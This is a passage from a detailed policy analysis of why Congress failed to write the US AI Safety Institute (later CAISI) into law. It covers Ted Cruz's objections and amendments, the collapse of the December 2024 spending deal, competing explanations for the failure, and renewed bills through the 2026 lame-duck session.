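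If the agreement of 17 December had passed unchanged, the institute would still have had no statute on 3 January, so Musk and Trump did not cause its authorization to fail. They ended the chances of a group of other technology bills, some of which ARI also supported. The two failures are easy to confuse because they happened in the same week.

The continuing resolution ended supporters' last realistic chance of writing the institute into law that year, but it kept the institute funded until March. Such resolutions generally let agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate.

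### What became of the other riders

The bills dropped from the spending agreement did better in the next Congress than the institute. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, and Trump signed it the following month. Communications Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act, 5 Other Tech and Telecom Bills* reports that the House also approved the NTIA's renewal, the 6G bill and a bill on semiconductor supply chains within the same two days.

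| Measure | NDAA of 7 December 2024 | Spending bill of 17 December | Spending law of 21 December | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization of the AI Safety Institute | Left out | Left out | Left out | Still no statute |
| Regional Tech Hubs | Included | | | Law through the NDAA |
| Replacement of Huawei and ZTE equipment | Included | | | Law through the NDAA |
| AI Security Center at the NSA | Included | | | Law through the NDAA |
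| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | Left out, except for a plan and a report | Included | Removed | Law in December 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Left out | Included | Removed | Law in May 2025 |
| Renewal of the NTIA | Left out | Included | Removed | Passed the House in April 2025 |
| 6G task force | Left out | Included | Removed | Passed the House in April 2025 |

Negotiators dropped the Senate's version of the limits on investment in China from the defense bill, put another version in the spending bill, and lost it when the agreement collapsed. The limits became law on 18 December 2025 in the following year's defense act, according to CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, a reprint of notes to the federal code. Their supporters had started 2025 with a text that the leaders of both parties had already accepted, while Obernolte had only the bill that his own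 committee had approved.

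## The objections, and how a few senators could stop the bill

Neither larger bill included the institute. In December 2024 Axios reported that lawmakers had hoped to add several AI bills to must-pass legislation but could not because of "a few Senate Republican hold-outs". Its example was the AI Safety Institute bill, and the only hold-out it named was Ted Cruz of Texas. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, had explained his objections in July, when the committee approved the bill.

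### Cruz's case

At that meeting Cruz said European governments let technocrats micromanage companies, while the United States had mostly left the early internet alone. He thought this explained why the American economy, once about the same size as the EU's, was now nearly 50 percent larger, and he gave a Democrat, Bill Clinton, much of the credit. His prepared remarks are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He wanted AI laws to be "incremental and targeted", like his own TAKE IT DOWN Act, which dealt with deepfakes that were already hurting people. He said the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical".

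Cruz also distrusted the companies asking for the institute. He argued that AI firms exaggerated the dangers of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the new bureaucracy because it would protect them from competitors. He called this "regulatory capture". The campaign's letters could not persuade someone who believed this. Cantwell pointed out to the committee how hard it was to get Public Knowledge and Palantir to sign the same letter, but anyone who shared Cruz's view would already expect a long list of AI companies to ask Congress for a new body.

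Cruz said the bill took the tasks Biden had given NIST and codified "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and people from big tech, MeriTalk reported. He expected the institute to turn NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks into the standard by which agencies regulated AI. Because NIST's new edition of the framework for generative AI listed environmental impacts among the risks, he predicted developers would have to assess each product's effect on the climate. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reported this as a requirement of the bill, but it was Cruz's guess about what agencies would do later. Cantwell told the committee that the bill placed no new requirement on companies.

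Cruz also complained that the Commerce Department had told Congress almost nothing about the agreement it signed with the British institute in April. The bill would have directed officials to build more such alliances. He warned that "Washington bureaucrats" could use them to "backdoor" EU rules into American policy, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*.

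Senator Ted Cruz was still opposed during the lame-duck session. On 21 November, the week the new international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco, he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. GovAI was about to host a conference in the city with the British institute, and Cruz asked whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) publicized the request. GovAI said it was aware of the request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on ‘onerous’ AI* (2024).

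Most of Cruz's letter (copy from the Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) dealt with European regulation, alleged censorship and GovAI's legal duties, but a few sentences concerned the American institute. He noted that GovAI belonged to the institute's consortium. He also wrote that NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, which cited GovAI several times, "is expected to act as a regulatory framework", but did not say who expected this. He complained that the administration was coordinating with Britain and the EU without explicit direction from Congress. The Senate bill would have supplied that direction, but Cruz wanted Congress to restrain the cooperation rather than approve it. He did not mention the bill, so the letter is evidence of his opinion of the institute at the time, not of anything he did to the bill's text.

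### The amendments

The table lists Cruz's amendments to the Senate bill. Readers can check what he proposed and who voted with him in Forbes's recording of the July meeting, which has an automatic transcript. Todd Young, the bill's chief Republican sponsor, also sat on the committee.

| What the amendment would have done | Outcome | Young's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Stop agencies from forcing environmental or climate assessments on AI developers | Rejected, 14–12 | For |
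| Rescind Biden's executive order on AI | Rejected, 14–12 | For |
| Require both chambers to approve any agreement with a foreign government on AI oversight | Rejected, 15–11 | Against |
| Forbid agencies to promote equity rules for AI systems | Adopted with other agreed changes | No separate vote |
| Keep people linked to big tech companies out of AI policy work | Adopted with other agreed changes | No separate vote |
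| Replace the bill with a ten-year bar on Biden's order and anything similar | No vote in the recording | |

The last of these was the most hostile. Axios reported that Cruz proposed an amendment to replace the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order, the AI Bill of Rights (a set of non-binding principles from the Biden White House) and anything like them. It also reported that no other senator supported the amendment.

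In the recording, Cruz forced votes on three amendments to this bill, but not on the moratorium. He probably filed it but did not ask for a vote on it. Axios is very unlikely to have meant the amendment to rescind Biden's order, because twelve Republicans voted for it. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) mentions two more proposals that are not in the recording. One would have removed the section establishing the institute, and the other would have barred the President from regulating AI "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress". Both may have been parts of the moratorium.

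Cruz presented his amendment on international agreements as a way to make sure Congress was notified, but the text he read out would have kept each agreement from taking effect until the House and Senate passed a joint resolution approving it. Cantwell replied that the Commerce Department should not need an act of Congress to study aerospace materials with Japan. Her example was a poor fit, since the amendment covered only agreements on the oversight and regulation of AI in the private sector. But the amendment would have covered the institute's memorandum with Britain, and Congress seldom passes a joint resolution quickly. Young was the only Republican to vote against the amendment.

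Cruz did win the amendment on equity. Its text, as quoted by Transformer, would have required the President to prohibit federal agencies from telling developers that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or that they should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, thought this would destroy the bill and "gut" both Biden's order and any future federal action on AI. That seems exaggerated. The institute would not have needed to discuss equity to test whether a model helped people build weapons, though the amendment would have stopped much of the government's work on discrimination by AI systems.

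Cantwell accepted the amendment without a fight. A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats told IT Brew (2024) that Cantwell did not want to give Cruz a platform or delay the bill, and that there would be "many opportunities to fix the legislation". In other words, the Democrats planned to weaken or remove the text later. The bill got through committee in a morning, but Cruz now knew that he could not count on keeping the amendment, so he had little reason to let the bill through in exchange for it in the final negotiations.

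### Scalise and the conservative press

The most senior House critic of AI legislation was Steve Scalise, the majority leader, who helped decide which bills Republicans brought to the floor. In June 2024 he told Fox News that Congress should not create "some new regulatory structure" and spend billions to do what companies were already doing. He said new rules would slow American firms down "to solve a problem that doesn't exist", and that existing laws covered some of the real problems. He was responding to the Senate's AI working group, led by Chuck Schumer, which had just recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense.

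Scalise had also met with Republicans on the House AI task force that month. Axios reported that his office called the meeting a "first step" towards a party position. Jay Obernolte, the task force's chairman, who attended, said Scalise had made clear where he stood on universal licensing, "spinning up new federal agencies" and new bureaucracy. French Hill, another Republican on the task force, agreed with Scalise and preferred to handle AI sector by sector under existing law.

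It is unclear whether the institute fell under any of this, since it already existed, sat inside a much older agency and could not license anyone. Obernolte evidently thought a bill on it could pass the test, because he introduced one three months after hearing Scalise's views. He had told Fox News that he would take Scalise "a short list" of easy, basic AI bills. He drafted the bill to fit that audience, with a $10 million authorization, an expiry date and a name without "safety" in it. A strict reader could still call a permanent federal AI center new bureaucracy, and Scalise never said publicly how he read it.

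Conservative commentary in the lame-duck weeks had less to do with the institute. In The American Spectator's *Chuck Schumer Is Dead Wrong on AI* (2024), the tech analyst Mark Anthony accused Schumer of "racing to regulate" AI before he lost his majority. Anthony was writing about software that recommends rents and hotel prices, and he did not mention the institute. He argued that people easily overlook the harm regulation does because they don't miss tools that were never invented. He also quoted Speaker Mike Johnson, who wanted to "resist overregulating". The article shows how wary Republicans were of AI bills that December, and that wariness could hurt a small voluntary programme even if nobody examined it closely.

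### How far the replies go

Opponents mainly argued that voluntary standards tend to become binding, that a body built by one administration reflects that administration's aims, and that Congress should not make such a body permanent just before a new administration that may not want it takes office.

Supporters replied that the bill gave nobody the power to restrict a model, and that Republicans had sponsored it. In December, Young told Axios that he would reintroduce the bill the next year and was "happy to call it something else" or edit it to meet anyone's concerns. He also said that "there has never been a person that has offered a substantive objection to it".

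The supporters were right that the text of the institute's bill set no mandatory standards, and Cruz came close to admitting it. Later in the July meeting, he attacked a different bill, by the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, as the only AI bill that day that contemplated mandatory standards.

But Cruz feared what others would do with the standards afterwards, and the supporters' reply did not address that. The Thune-Klobuchar bill, which the committee approved minutes after the institute's bill, would have had NIST recommend guardrails to agencies for "high-impact" AI systems. The original text of the institute's bill also had the institute help agencies adapt NIST's risk framework to their own sectors if the agency heads thought it appropriate. An agency with regulatory powers could then have made the recommendations or the adapted framework compulsory.

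This is a reason to watch those agencies, but a weak reason to oppose writing the institute into law. NIST was already writing the guidance and would continue whether or not the bill passed. Turning the guidance into a rule would have required a separate decision by an agency or Congress, and Cruz could have fought that decision when it came.

The claim that the institute served Biden's aims had some basis in 2024, since its director had come from his White House. Young's record is the best evidence against it. He voted to rescind Biden's order, and a few minutes later the motion to approve the bill, which he cosponsored, passed. He clearly saw no contradiction in wanting the institute without the order. Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, the other Republican cosponsors on the committee, also voted to rescind. The bill would have let Trump's appointees choose the institute's staff and priorities,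 and in 2025 his Commerce Secretary changed its name and mission without difficulty.

Neither reply addresses regulatory capture, the part of Cruz's argument that did not depend on who was President. Companies would have been guaranteed a say in the institute's standards through its consortium, and the Future of Life Institute, which wanted stronger oversight, also worried that companies would gain influence through donations. Cruz's amendment on people linked to big tech addressed part of the problem. For the rest, supporters could only point out that small firms and critics of the industry could join the consortium too.

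The opponents' strongest objection was about timing. Cruz had told the committee in July that he expected Trump, if elected, to rescind Biden's order on his first day. Because the institute rested on a Secretary's decision, the new administration would be free to decide whether to keep it unless Congress wrote it into law first. The campaigners could not deny this, because it was why they wanted the statute before January. Young's offer to try again the next year also suggested that waiting was tolerable.

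Thune made the better argument for acting anyway, though he was defending his own bill. He told Cruz that executive orders "come and go with every administration" and that legislation creates more certainty. That is a good reason for a law, but a law passed by the incoming Congress in 2025 would have given companies the same certainty.

Young's claim that nobody had offered a substantive objection was therefore too strong. Cruz had offered one about international agreements, and Young had helped to vote it down. Young could fairly have said that few people objected to the tests and guidelines themselves. His offer of a new name also meant less than it sounded in 2024, because Obernolte's bill already had one and had got no further. He did keep his word, and the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) calls the body the Center for Artificial Intelligence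 Standards and Innovation.

### How Cruz could stop it

A senator in the minority can't defeat a bill that most of the chamber supports, but in December he can block it by making it take more time than the leaders will spend on it. Cruz had three ways to do that.

He could object to unanimous consent. In June, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming was the only senator to object to the DEFIANCE Act, the bill on sexually explicit deepfakes, and her objection was enough to stop it that day. The Senate passed the same bill without dissent in July. Senators can use such an objection to bargain, but the last two weeks of a Congress may not leave time for that, as the summer does.

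Republicans also complained that they had few other ways to change a bill. At the July meeting, Eric Schmitt of Missouri said that senators almost never got floor votes on amendments, and Thune agreed. So a senator who wanted a different text had good reason to hold the bill up until the sponsors changed it.

Schumer could have overcome an objection with 60 votes to end debate. His caucus had 51 seats and the bill had four Republican cosponsors, so he needed five more votes even if all 55 senators voted with him. He may have been able to get some of those five. The transcript of the July meeting shows three Republicans who were not cosponsors, Thune, Jerry Moran and Shelley Moore Capito, voting for the more expensive CREATE AI Act. But the attempt would have taken days that Schumer wanted for judges and government funding.

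Cruz's customary say over riders from his committee was more useful, because he could refuse one without giving a speech or casting a vote.

The first CR is a partial test of whether he used this power. It included three of his own bills, among them the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Hill Heat's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee* (2024) records what the committee approved on 31 July, and in December the committee published a list of its members' bills in the CR. Five bills from the July meeting are on the December list, covering deepfakes, rural broadband, music tourism, hotel fees and the poisoning of young people. None of the eight AI bills that Cantwell had promoted at the meeting is on it, even though three of them had passed in the same uncontroversial block as the five.

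The pattern is consistent with a Republican veto on Cantwell's AI agenda but does not prove one. The list comes from a press release and may be incomplete. It also omits a bill on American leadership in technical standards, which Cruz had called "sensible". Party leaders who simply wanted no AI programmes in the continuing resolution would have produced much the same list.

Cantwell had the same power over Cruz's riders and could have refused to clear the TAKE IT DOWN Act until he cleared the institute bill. Nothing public indicates that she tried. Klobuchar, a Democrat, cosponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and delaying help for deepfake victims to write an existing institute into law would have been hard to defend.

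Such a threat was weaker still because Cruz was to take over as chairman in January and would then decide which bills the committee considered. He could bring back anything he lost in December, while Cantwell would need his cooperation to do the same. Delay therefore favored him, which gave him a third source of leverage without his having to do anything.

No public record shows that Cruz placed a formal hold on the Senate bill or objected to it on the floor. The Senate's record lists no floor action other than the bill's placement on the calendar on 18 December, so it shows no request to pass the bill that he could have objected to. A private hold would not appear in that record. Cruz came closest to a public warning at the end of the July meeting, when he said that he had allowed several bills to pass by voice vote to save time, that many needed considerable work, and that he "will not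 support a number of them on the floor" until that work was done. He did not specify which bills he would not support.

The claim that he and a few colleagues kept the institute out of must-pass legislation therefore rests on Axios's reporting. Axios named no other hold-out and described no particular conversation or refusal. It published the article the week before the first CR came out, so its account could explain why the text was missing from the defense bill, but not how the talks on the CR ended. Schumer's complaint that Senate Republicans walked away from AI legislation after the election is consistent with the claim, though he had an obvious interest in blaming them.

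## Why it failed: the explanations compared

Axios blamed a few Senate holdouts for the institute's exclusion. Others who followed the two bills blamed the election result or the crowded calendar, and differences between their texts suggest another explanation. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and Chuck Schumer gave two of them in a single speech.

### The election and the reason to wait

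On 12 November 2024, a week after the election, Axios reported that negotiations over AI bills would probably shrink and that the larger bipartisan ambitions for technology law were "all but dead". Republicans had won the Senate and were about to keep the House, so they had little reason to make deals with Democrats in December when they could write the bills themselves in January. An industry source expected Congress to pass a short stopgap and Republicans to leave anything big until Trump took office, which is roughly what happened.

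A Republican could reason this way without disliking the institute. A senator who wanted to change its name or mission would have had to bargain for the change in December, but could expect to get it a month later without bargaining, along with the credit for the law. The campaigners' warning that Trump might close the institute was unlikely to persuade his own party.

Schumer gave the same explanation on the Senate floor on 10 December, three days after the defense negotiators published their text. According to the Congressional Record (2024), he said he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to have the committees keep looking for a way to finish AI legislation by the end of the year. He said they were "feeling quite good about that" until the election, after which "Senate Republicans chose to walk away" and abandoned more than a year of work. The agreement, as he described it, did not commit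 either leader to passing a bill.

Later in the speech, Schumer narrowed the accusation. He thanked Todd Young and Mike Rounds, said many of his Republican colleagues were as committed as he was, and asked the Senate not to let a "handful" of Republicans stop its work on AI. Both versions could be true if most Republican senators would have accepted a deal but, having won, saw no need to overrule the few who objected. Schumer did not say this. He named no opponent or bill, so it isn't certain that he meant the institute.

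He also spoke of that year's AI legislation in the past tense and looked forward to "opportunities to move the ball forward on AI next year". The first CR came out a week later. He had discussed the package with Johnson, but he seems to have given up on it before the leaders had finished the last bill that could have carried it.

### The other explanations

Axios published its account of the hold-outs in the same week as Schumer's speech. *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), also from Axios, gave the same account of the defense bill and again named only Ted Cruz. Cruz's stated reason was that the AI bills extended the Biden administration's approach to regulation. This suggests a narrower explanation, that the institute failed because of its association with Biden.

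No negotiator has publicly blamed the bills' text or funding for the failure. The evidence for that explanation is mostly the bills themselves, which differed on the name, the lifespan and the $10 million, and Bill Foster's complaint about Republicans and spending.

*Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024), from the startup advocacy group Engine, attributed the likely failure of several AI and telecommunications bills to "a slimmed down priority list and a condensed end-of-year timeline". In mid-November, Axios had also pointed to the short calendar.

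| Explanation | What it predicts for 2024 | What it predicts for later years |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans gained by waiting | Talks go well until 5 November, then stop | Republicans pass their own version in 2025 |
| A few senators blocked the bill | Trouble starts before the election, and the objectors' own bills advance | The bill stays stuck while the objectors keep their power |
| The institute was Biden's | Similar bills with no tie to Biden get through | Authorization becomes easier once Trump's officials rename and keep the institute |
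| The chambers had no agreed text or budget | Bills with a common text pass, and expensive ones fail | The bill passes once the chambers agree |
| Congress ran out of time | Small bills of every kind drop out | The bill passes in a Congress that has two years for it |

### Signs of trouble before 5 November

Schumer's account holds only if the talks were in good shape on election day, and some evidence suggests they were. That day, Axios listed the Senate bill on the institute among the research bills that the two chambers would try to pass before the Congress ended. A week later, Axios expected AI negotiations to shrink. This change is the best evidence that the election mattered, although both articles were forecasts from the same newsroom.

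The opposition predated the election, though. The Senate Commerce Committee had to reschedule its meeting on AI bills several times before July, when Cruz attacked the institute and twelve Republicans voted to rescind Biden's order. In September, senators of both parties assembled a package of amendments to the defense bill that did not include the institute, and Republicans could not have known then that they would win.

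Axios was hopeful on election day, but it still expected Congress and the White House to struggle to agree on AI regulation whoever won, and recalled that Johnson was wary of any "red tape" for AI developers. It also thought that if the talks failed, Schumer might bring his own AI package to the Senate floor to draw attention to the House Republicans' inaction. The House was the expected obstacle in early November, but five weeks later Schumer praised Johnson and blamed Senate Republicans.

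The objections predated the election, but the election probably made them less risky to act on. Until then, Cruz had to consider that Maria Cantwell might chair his committee for two more years.

### Bills that resembled the institute's

If Biden's name was the problem, similar bills without his name should have done better. The closest comparison is the CREATE AI Act, a bill on computing power for researchers. The same two committees had approved it, and its supporters also hoped to attach it to the defense bill. FGS Global, a consultancy, listed both it and the Senate bill on the institute as bipartisan proposals that would have to start again in the new Congress. Axios (2025) wrote that the CREATE AI Act had "almost made it across the finish line" and now faced opposition from Cruz, who might want to rename it first.

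The comparison is imperfect because the research resource was also tied to Biden. Engine credited his executive order for the pilot that was already running. The bill to renew the National Quantum Initiative Act did not have this problem, since Trump had signed the original act in 2018. It also failed, but the lack of a workable Senate text is enough to explain why.

The VET AI Act, on auditing AI systems, and Senator Ben Ray Luján's TEST AI Act also stalled in the same weeks, though neither would have made a Biden creation permanent. The auditing bill had a Republican co-leader, Shelley Moore Capito, and a spokesperson for its Democratic sponsor, John Hickenlooper, told Axios that they had already made small changes to meet other people's concerns. Cruz might have seen all these bills as part of Biden's agenda, but if so, he was counting bills as Biden's for little more than having Democratic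 support, and the institute's origins explain very little about why the campaign failed.

The DEFIANCE Act, by contrast, failed in the House after the Senate had passed it, so Senate hold-outs were not what stopped it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said in December that House Republican leaders were committed to moving the bill, but they did not do so before the Congress ended. Schumer did not mention this in his speech, and he had a reason to go easy on Johnson, with whom he hoped to keep negotiating.

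Bills that the objectors liked did advance. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act was in the first CR and became law five months after that agreement collapsed. Its success fits three of the explanations equally well. Cruz may have been able to block other people's riders and protect his own, the Senate had already accepted the bill's text by passing it, and a new Republican majority could take credit for it.

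The limits on investment in Chinese technology are better evidence for the value of waiting. In January 2025 Axios predicted that the China measures removed from the CR would pass once Republicans took over and could "take credit". The investment limits became law that December. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that the act authorized $150 million a year for two years to carry them out, fifteen times the yearly sum in the 2024 House bill on the institute.

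### Text, money and time

The money for the investment limits is further evidence that the institute's cost was not the obstacle. Disagreement over the text is a more plausible explanation. The House task force on AI, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, published 253 pages of recommendations on 17 December, the day the first continuing resolution came out. According to Axios, the report named no specific bills because the members could not agree on policy details.

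But that was a disagreement about AI law in general, and the institute was one of its easier parts. No negotiator has publicly described a failed attempt to merge the two bills. More likely, the leaders never got as far as needing a merged text. If so, the differences between the bills mattered only because they gave anyone unenthusiastic a convenient reason to leave the institute out.

Lack of time explains why the Senate did not pass the bill as a standalone measure. In his speech about AI, Schumer also said he had moved to end debate on two nominees to the National Labor Relations Board, with the first votes due the next day. He pressed for disaster aid as well. He was not going to take floor time from these priorities for a bill on a voluntary testing institute.

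A measure attached to a larger bill needs no floor time of its own, though, and the larger bills had room. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* gives the defense bill's length as 1,800 pages. On 6 December, Engine expected Congress to leave out a large bill on radio spectrum that would also have funded the Tech Hubs. The next day, the defense negotiators published a text that omitted most of the spectrum bill but included money for the hubs and a small spectrum auction. The negotiators could take the parts they wanted from a bill that had no time to pass, and they evidently did not want the ten pages on the institute.

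Leaders' attention was more limited than space for provisions. Schumer had cosponsored the institute's bill, but there is no account of him pressing for it as he did for the Antisemitism Awareness Act. Some leaders in both parties supported the institute, but none is known to have made authorizing it a condition for agreeing to anything else.

### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

Young and Cantwell reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026, about two months later than Young had promised. Obernolte introduced his new bill on 18 June 2026. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers throughout 2025, and Congress did not put the institute into law.

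| Date | Attempt or opportunity | Outcome for the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 becomes law | No authorization |
| 26 February 2026 | Young and Cantwell introduce S. 3952 | Still in the Commerce Committee on 18 July |
| 2 June 2026 | Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, finish a draft that covers CAISI and state AI laws | A discussion draft |
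| 18 June 2026 | Obernolte introduces H.R. 9363 | House Science Committee approves it on 25 June |
| 1 December 2026 | Negotiations over the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 continue | No public sign of an authorization |

The defense act for 2026 included several provisions on AI. Kraus describes a title on emerging technology, a framework for assessing the Defense Department's AI systems, and a committee of senior defense officials to plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most jobs that require human thinking. He does not mention an authorization of CAISI. A bill to establish the center was reintroduced two months later, which confirms that the act did not authorize it.

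Young and Cantwell adapted their bill to the new administration more in presentation than in text. Senator Todd Young's office, in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), described it as reflecting Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding of CAISI". The bill still gives NIST's director 90 days to set up the center and still defines its mission as helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. Its original sponsors are the same four senators as in April 2024, with Young now listed first and Cantwell second.

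Obernolte's draft with Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a section on CAISI among much larger proposals. One of these would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). This tied the center to one of the hardest fights in AI policy, which the 2024 bills had avoided. Two weeks later, Obernolte introduced a bill on the center alone, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its cosponsors included Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat.

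The separate bill is stronger in some respects than either of the 2024 bills. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to set up the center within 60 days and appoint its director within three months. The director would have a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy. But publishing the center's evaluations would be optional, testing would depend on voluntary agreements, and the whole section would expire after five years.

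The drafters combined the 2024 protections for companies' information, keeping the House's ban on regulatory use and adding an exemption from public disclosure like the Senate's. That difference between the chambers had therefore been fairly easy to settle, but the name was harder. The House bill calls the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, the Senate bill keeps the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the administration has since adopted a third name.

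The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 after adding duties to develop standards for AI agents, which act with little supervision, and to assess trends in autonomous AI research. Members postponed the argument about funding and the limit of 15 specially hired experts. Babin supported a larger sum but did not want it to "undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte expected to know the right amount when the bill was ready for the floor, so he evidently did not think it was ready in June.

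### The institute without Biden's name on it

By 2026 the institute had little remaining association with Biden. Trump's Secretary of Commerce had renamed it but kept it, a Republican was the lead sponsor in each chamber, and both bills left "safety" out of the center's name. If the association with Biden had been the main obstacle, authorization should have become easier.

Passing the legislation did not become noticeably easier in the House. The committee that voted unanimously had never been the obstacle. It had approved Obernolte's first bill by voice vote in 2024, when its Republican chairman was also a cosponsor.

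The bill did worse in the Senate than before. In 2024, the Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote less than four months after its introduction, according to MeriTalk. As of 18 July, the Senate listed the new version as still in that committee, now chaired by Cruz, after almost five months.

Cruz had time for other AI bills. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists the CHATBOT Act, with a new text by Cruz, the Democrat Brian Schatz and the Republican John Curtis, and an AI toy safety bill with a text by the Democrat Tammy Duckworth. Cruz was also planning a separate meeting on AI bills for 29 July. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that he wanted to use it for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law", but had not formally scheduled it eight days beforehand.

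This favors the explanation that a few powerful objectors mattered more than the institute's origins. It does not prove that Cruz was holding the new bill back, since committees take no action on most bills. His views may also have changed. In September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a Semafor report that Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. The Semafor report relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the bill would authorize CAISI.

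The renaming may also have weakened the case for a statute among Republicans, who could now pass one. In 2024 supporters wanted a law to protect the institute from the next President. That President turned out to be a Republican, and his appointees could change the institute's name and mission without asking Congress. Republicans who liked the changes had little reason to work for a law that would mostly limit their own party's Secretary of Commerce.

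The explanation that Republicans were waiting to take power fits December 2024 well, but it implies that they would then pass an authorization on their own terms. They did so for deepfakes and investment in China, but not for the institute. Lack of time explains even less of what happened later, because the 119th Congress had two years to act.

### The lame-duck session of 2026

Congress is now in another lame-duck session. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control on 3 January 2027, so they now have the reason to wait that Republicans had in 2024.

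For months, some Democrats had seen an advantage in waiting until the next Congress. In March, *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (2026), an article republished by Representative Ted Lieu's office, reported that Lieu thought Democrats would have more leverage over AI regulation then. In June, Semafor found that "a broad swath of Democrats" would rather wait until after the election. Cantwell replied "It's June" when Semafor's reporters asked whether Congress could still pass something that year.

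Cantwell may now want more than her bill offers. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan she published on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before releasing a model. She could become chairwoman of the Commerce Committee again in January, so she has less reason to settle for a voluntary center in December.

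But Democrats have less to gain by waiting than Republicans did in 2024, because Trump will still be President and can veto what they pass. Republicans also have a reason to offer better terms while they still hold the majority, a point the article on Lieu's website made about AI legislation in general.

The bills that could include an authorization are in trouble for other reasons. According to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026), government funding runs out after 11 December, and lawmakers returned on 30 November with three working weeks left. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee, wants any stopgap to last only until February, when her party will be stronger.

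The House has passed its defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Senate Democrats blocked debate on 14 July, when a motion to begin it failed 50–46, and the Senate had still not taken up the bill in early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the size of the budget. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future "uncertain and politically complicated".

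The push to add AI measures to the defense bill concerns chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that a scandal over the head of the chipmaker Nvidia gave new force to proposals for tighter limits on sales to China, and that both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries supported adding restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also names chip exports as the AI subject on which Congress may act before January. As of 1 December, there was no public sign that the negotiators had agreed to authorize CAISI.

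After the June meeting, Representative Zoe Lofgren's office said she hoped the House would take up the committee's AI bills before the Congress ended. Obernolte's bill and Young's will both expire on 3 January unless the House and Senate act this month. If Congress authorizes the institute in December, that would be evidence against the idea that an incoming majority always prefers to wait. Another failure would be harder to interpret, because the defense bill might fail too.

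### How far the evidence goes

A combination of these explanations fits the record best. A few Republican senators objected to the institute before the election. Their party's victory then gave other Republicans less reason to overrule them and made Cruz the next chairman. The objections were more effective because so little time was left that the only realistic route was to attach the bill to other legislation. The differences in text and money seem to have been minor. The Biden label may have been the reason for some objections in 2024, but removing it has not been enough to get the bill passed.

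Republican reluctance probably mattered. Schumer cited it on the record, though he is a partisan who had his own failure to explain. Axios's November article deserves some weight because it appeared before anyone knew what the defense bill would contain, so its explanation of why Republicans would wait could not have been fitted to the outcome.

The claim that Cruz in particular kept the institute out is less well supported. Axios did not attribute it to anyone, and its article appeared in the week of Schumer's speech and quoted the speech, so the two accounts may share a source. Axios repeated the claim in 2026, but that adds no independent support. Cruz, Cantwell and Johnson have not publicly described their part in the negotiations over the institute. A draft rider with the committees' comments, or a plain account from one of the staff who handled it, would be stronger evidence than any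 of the public statements so far.
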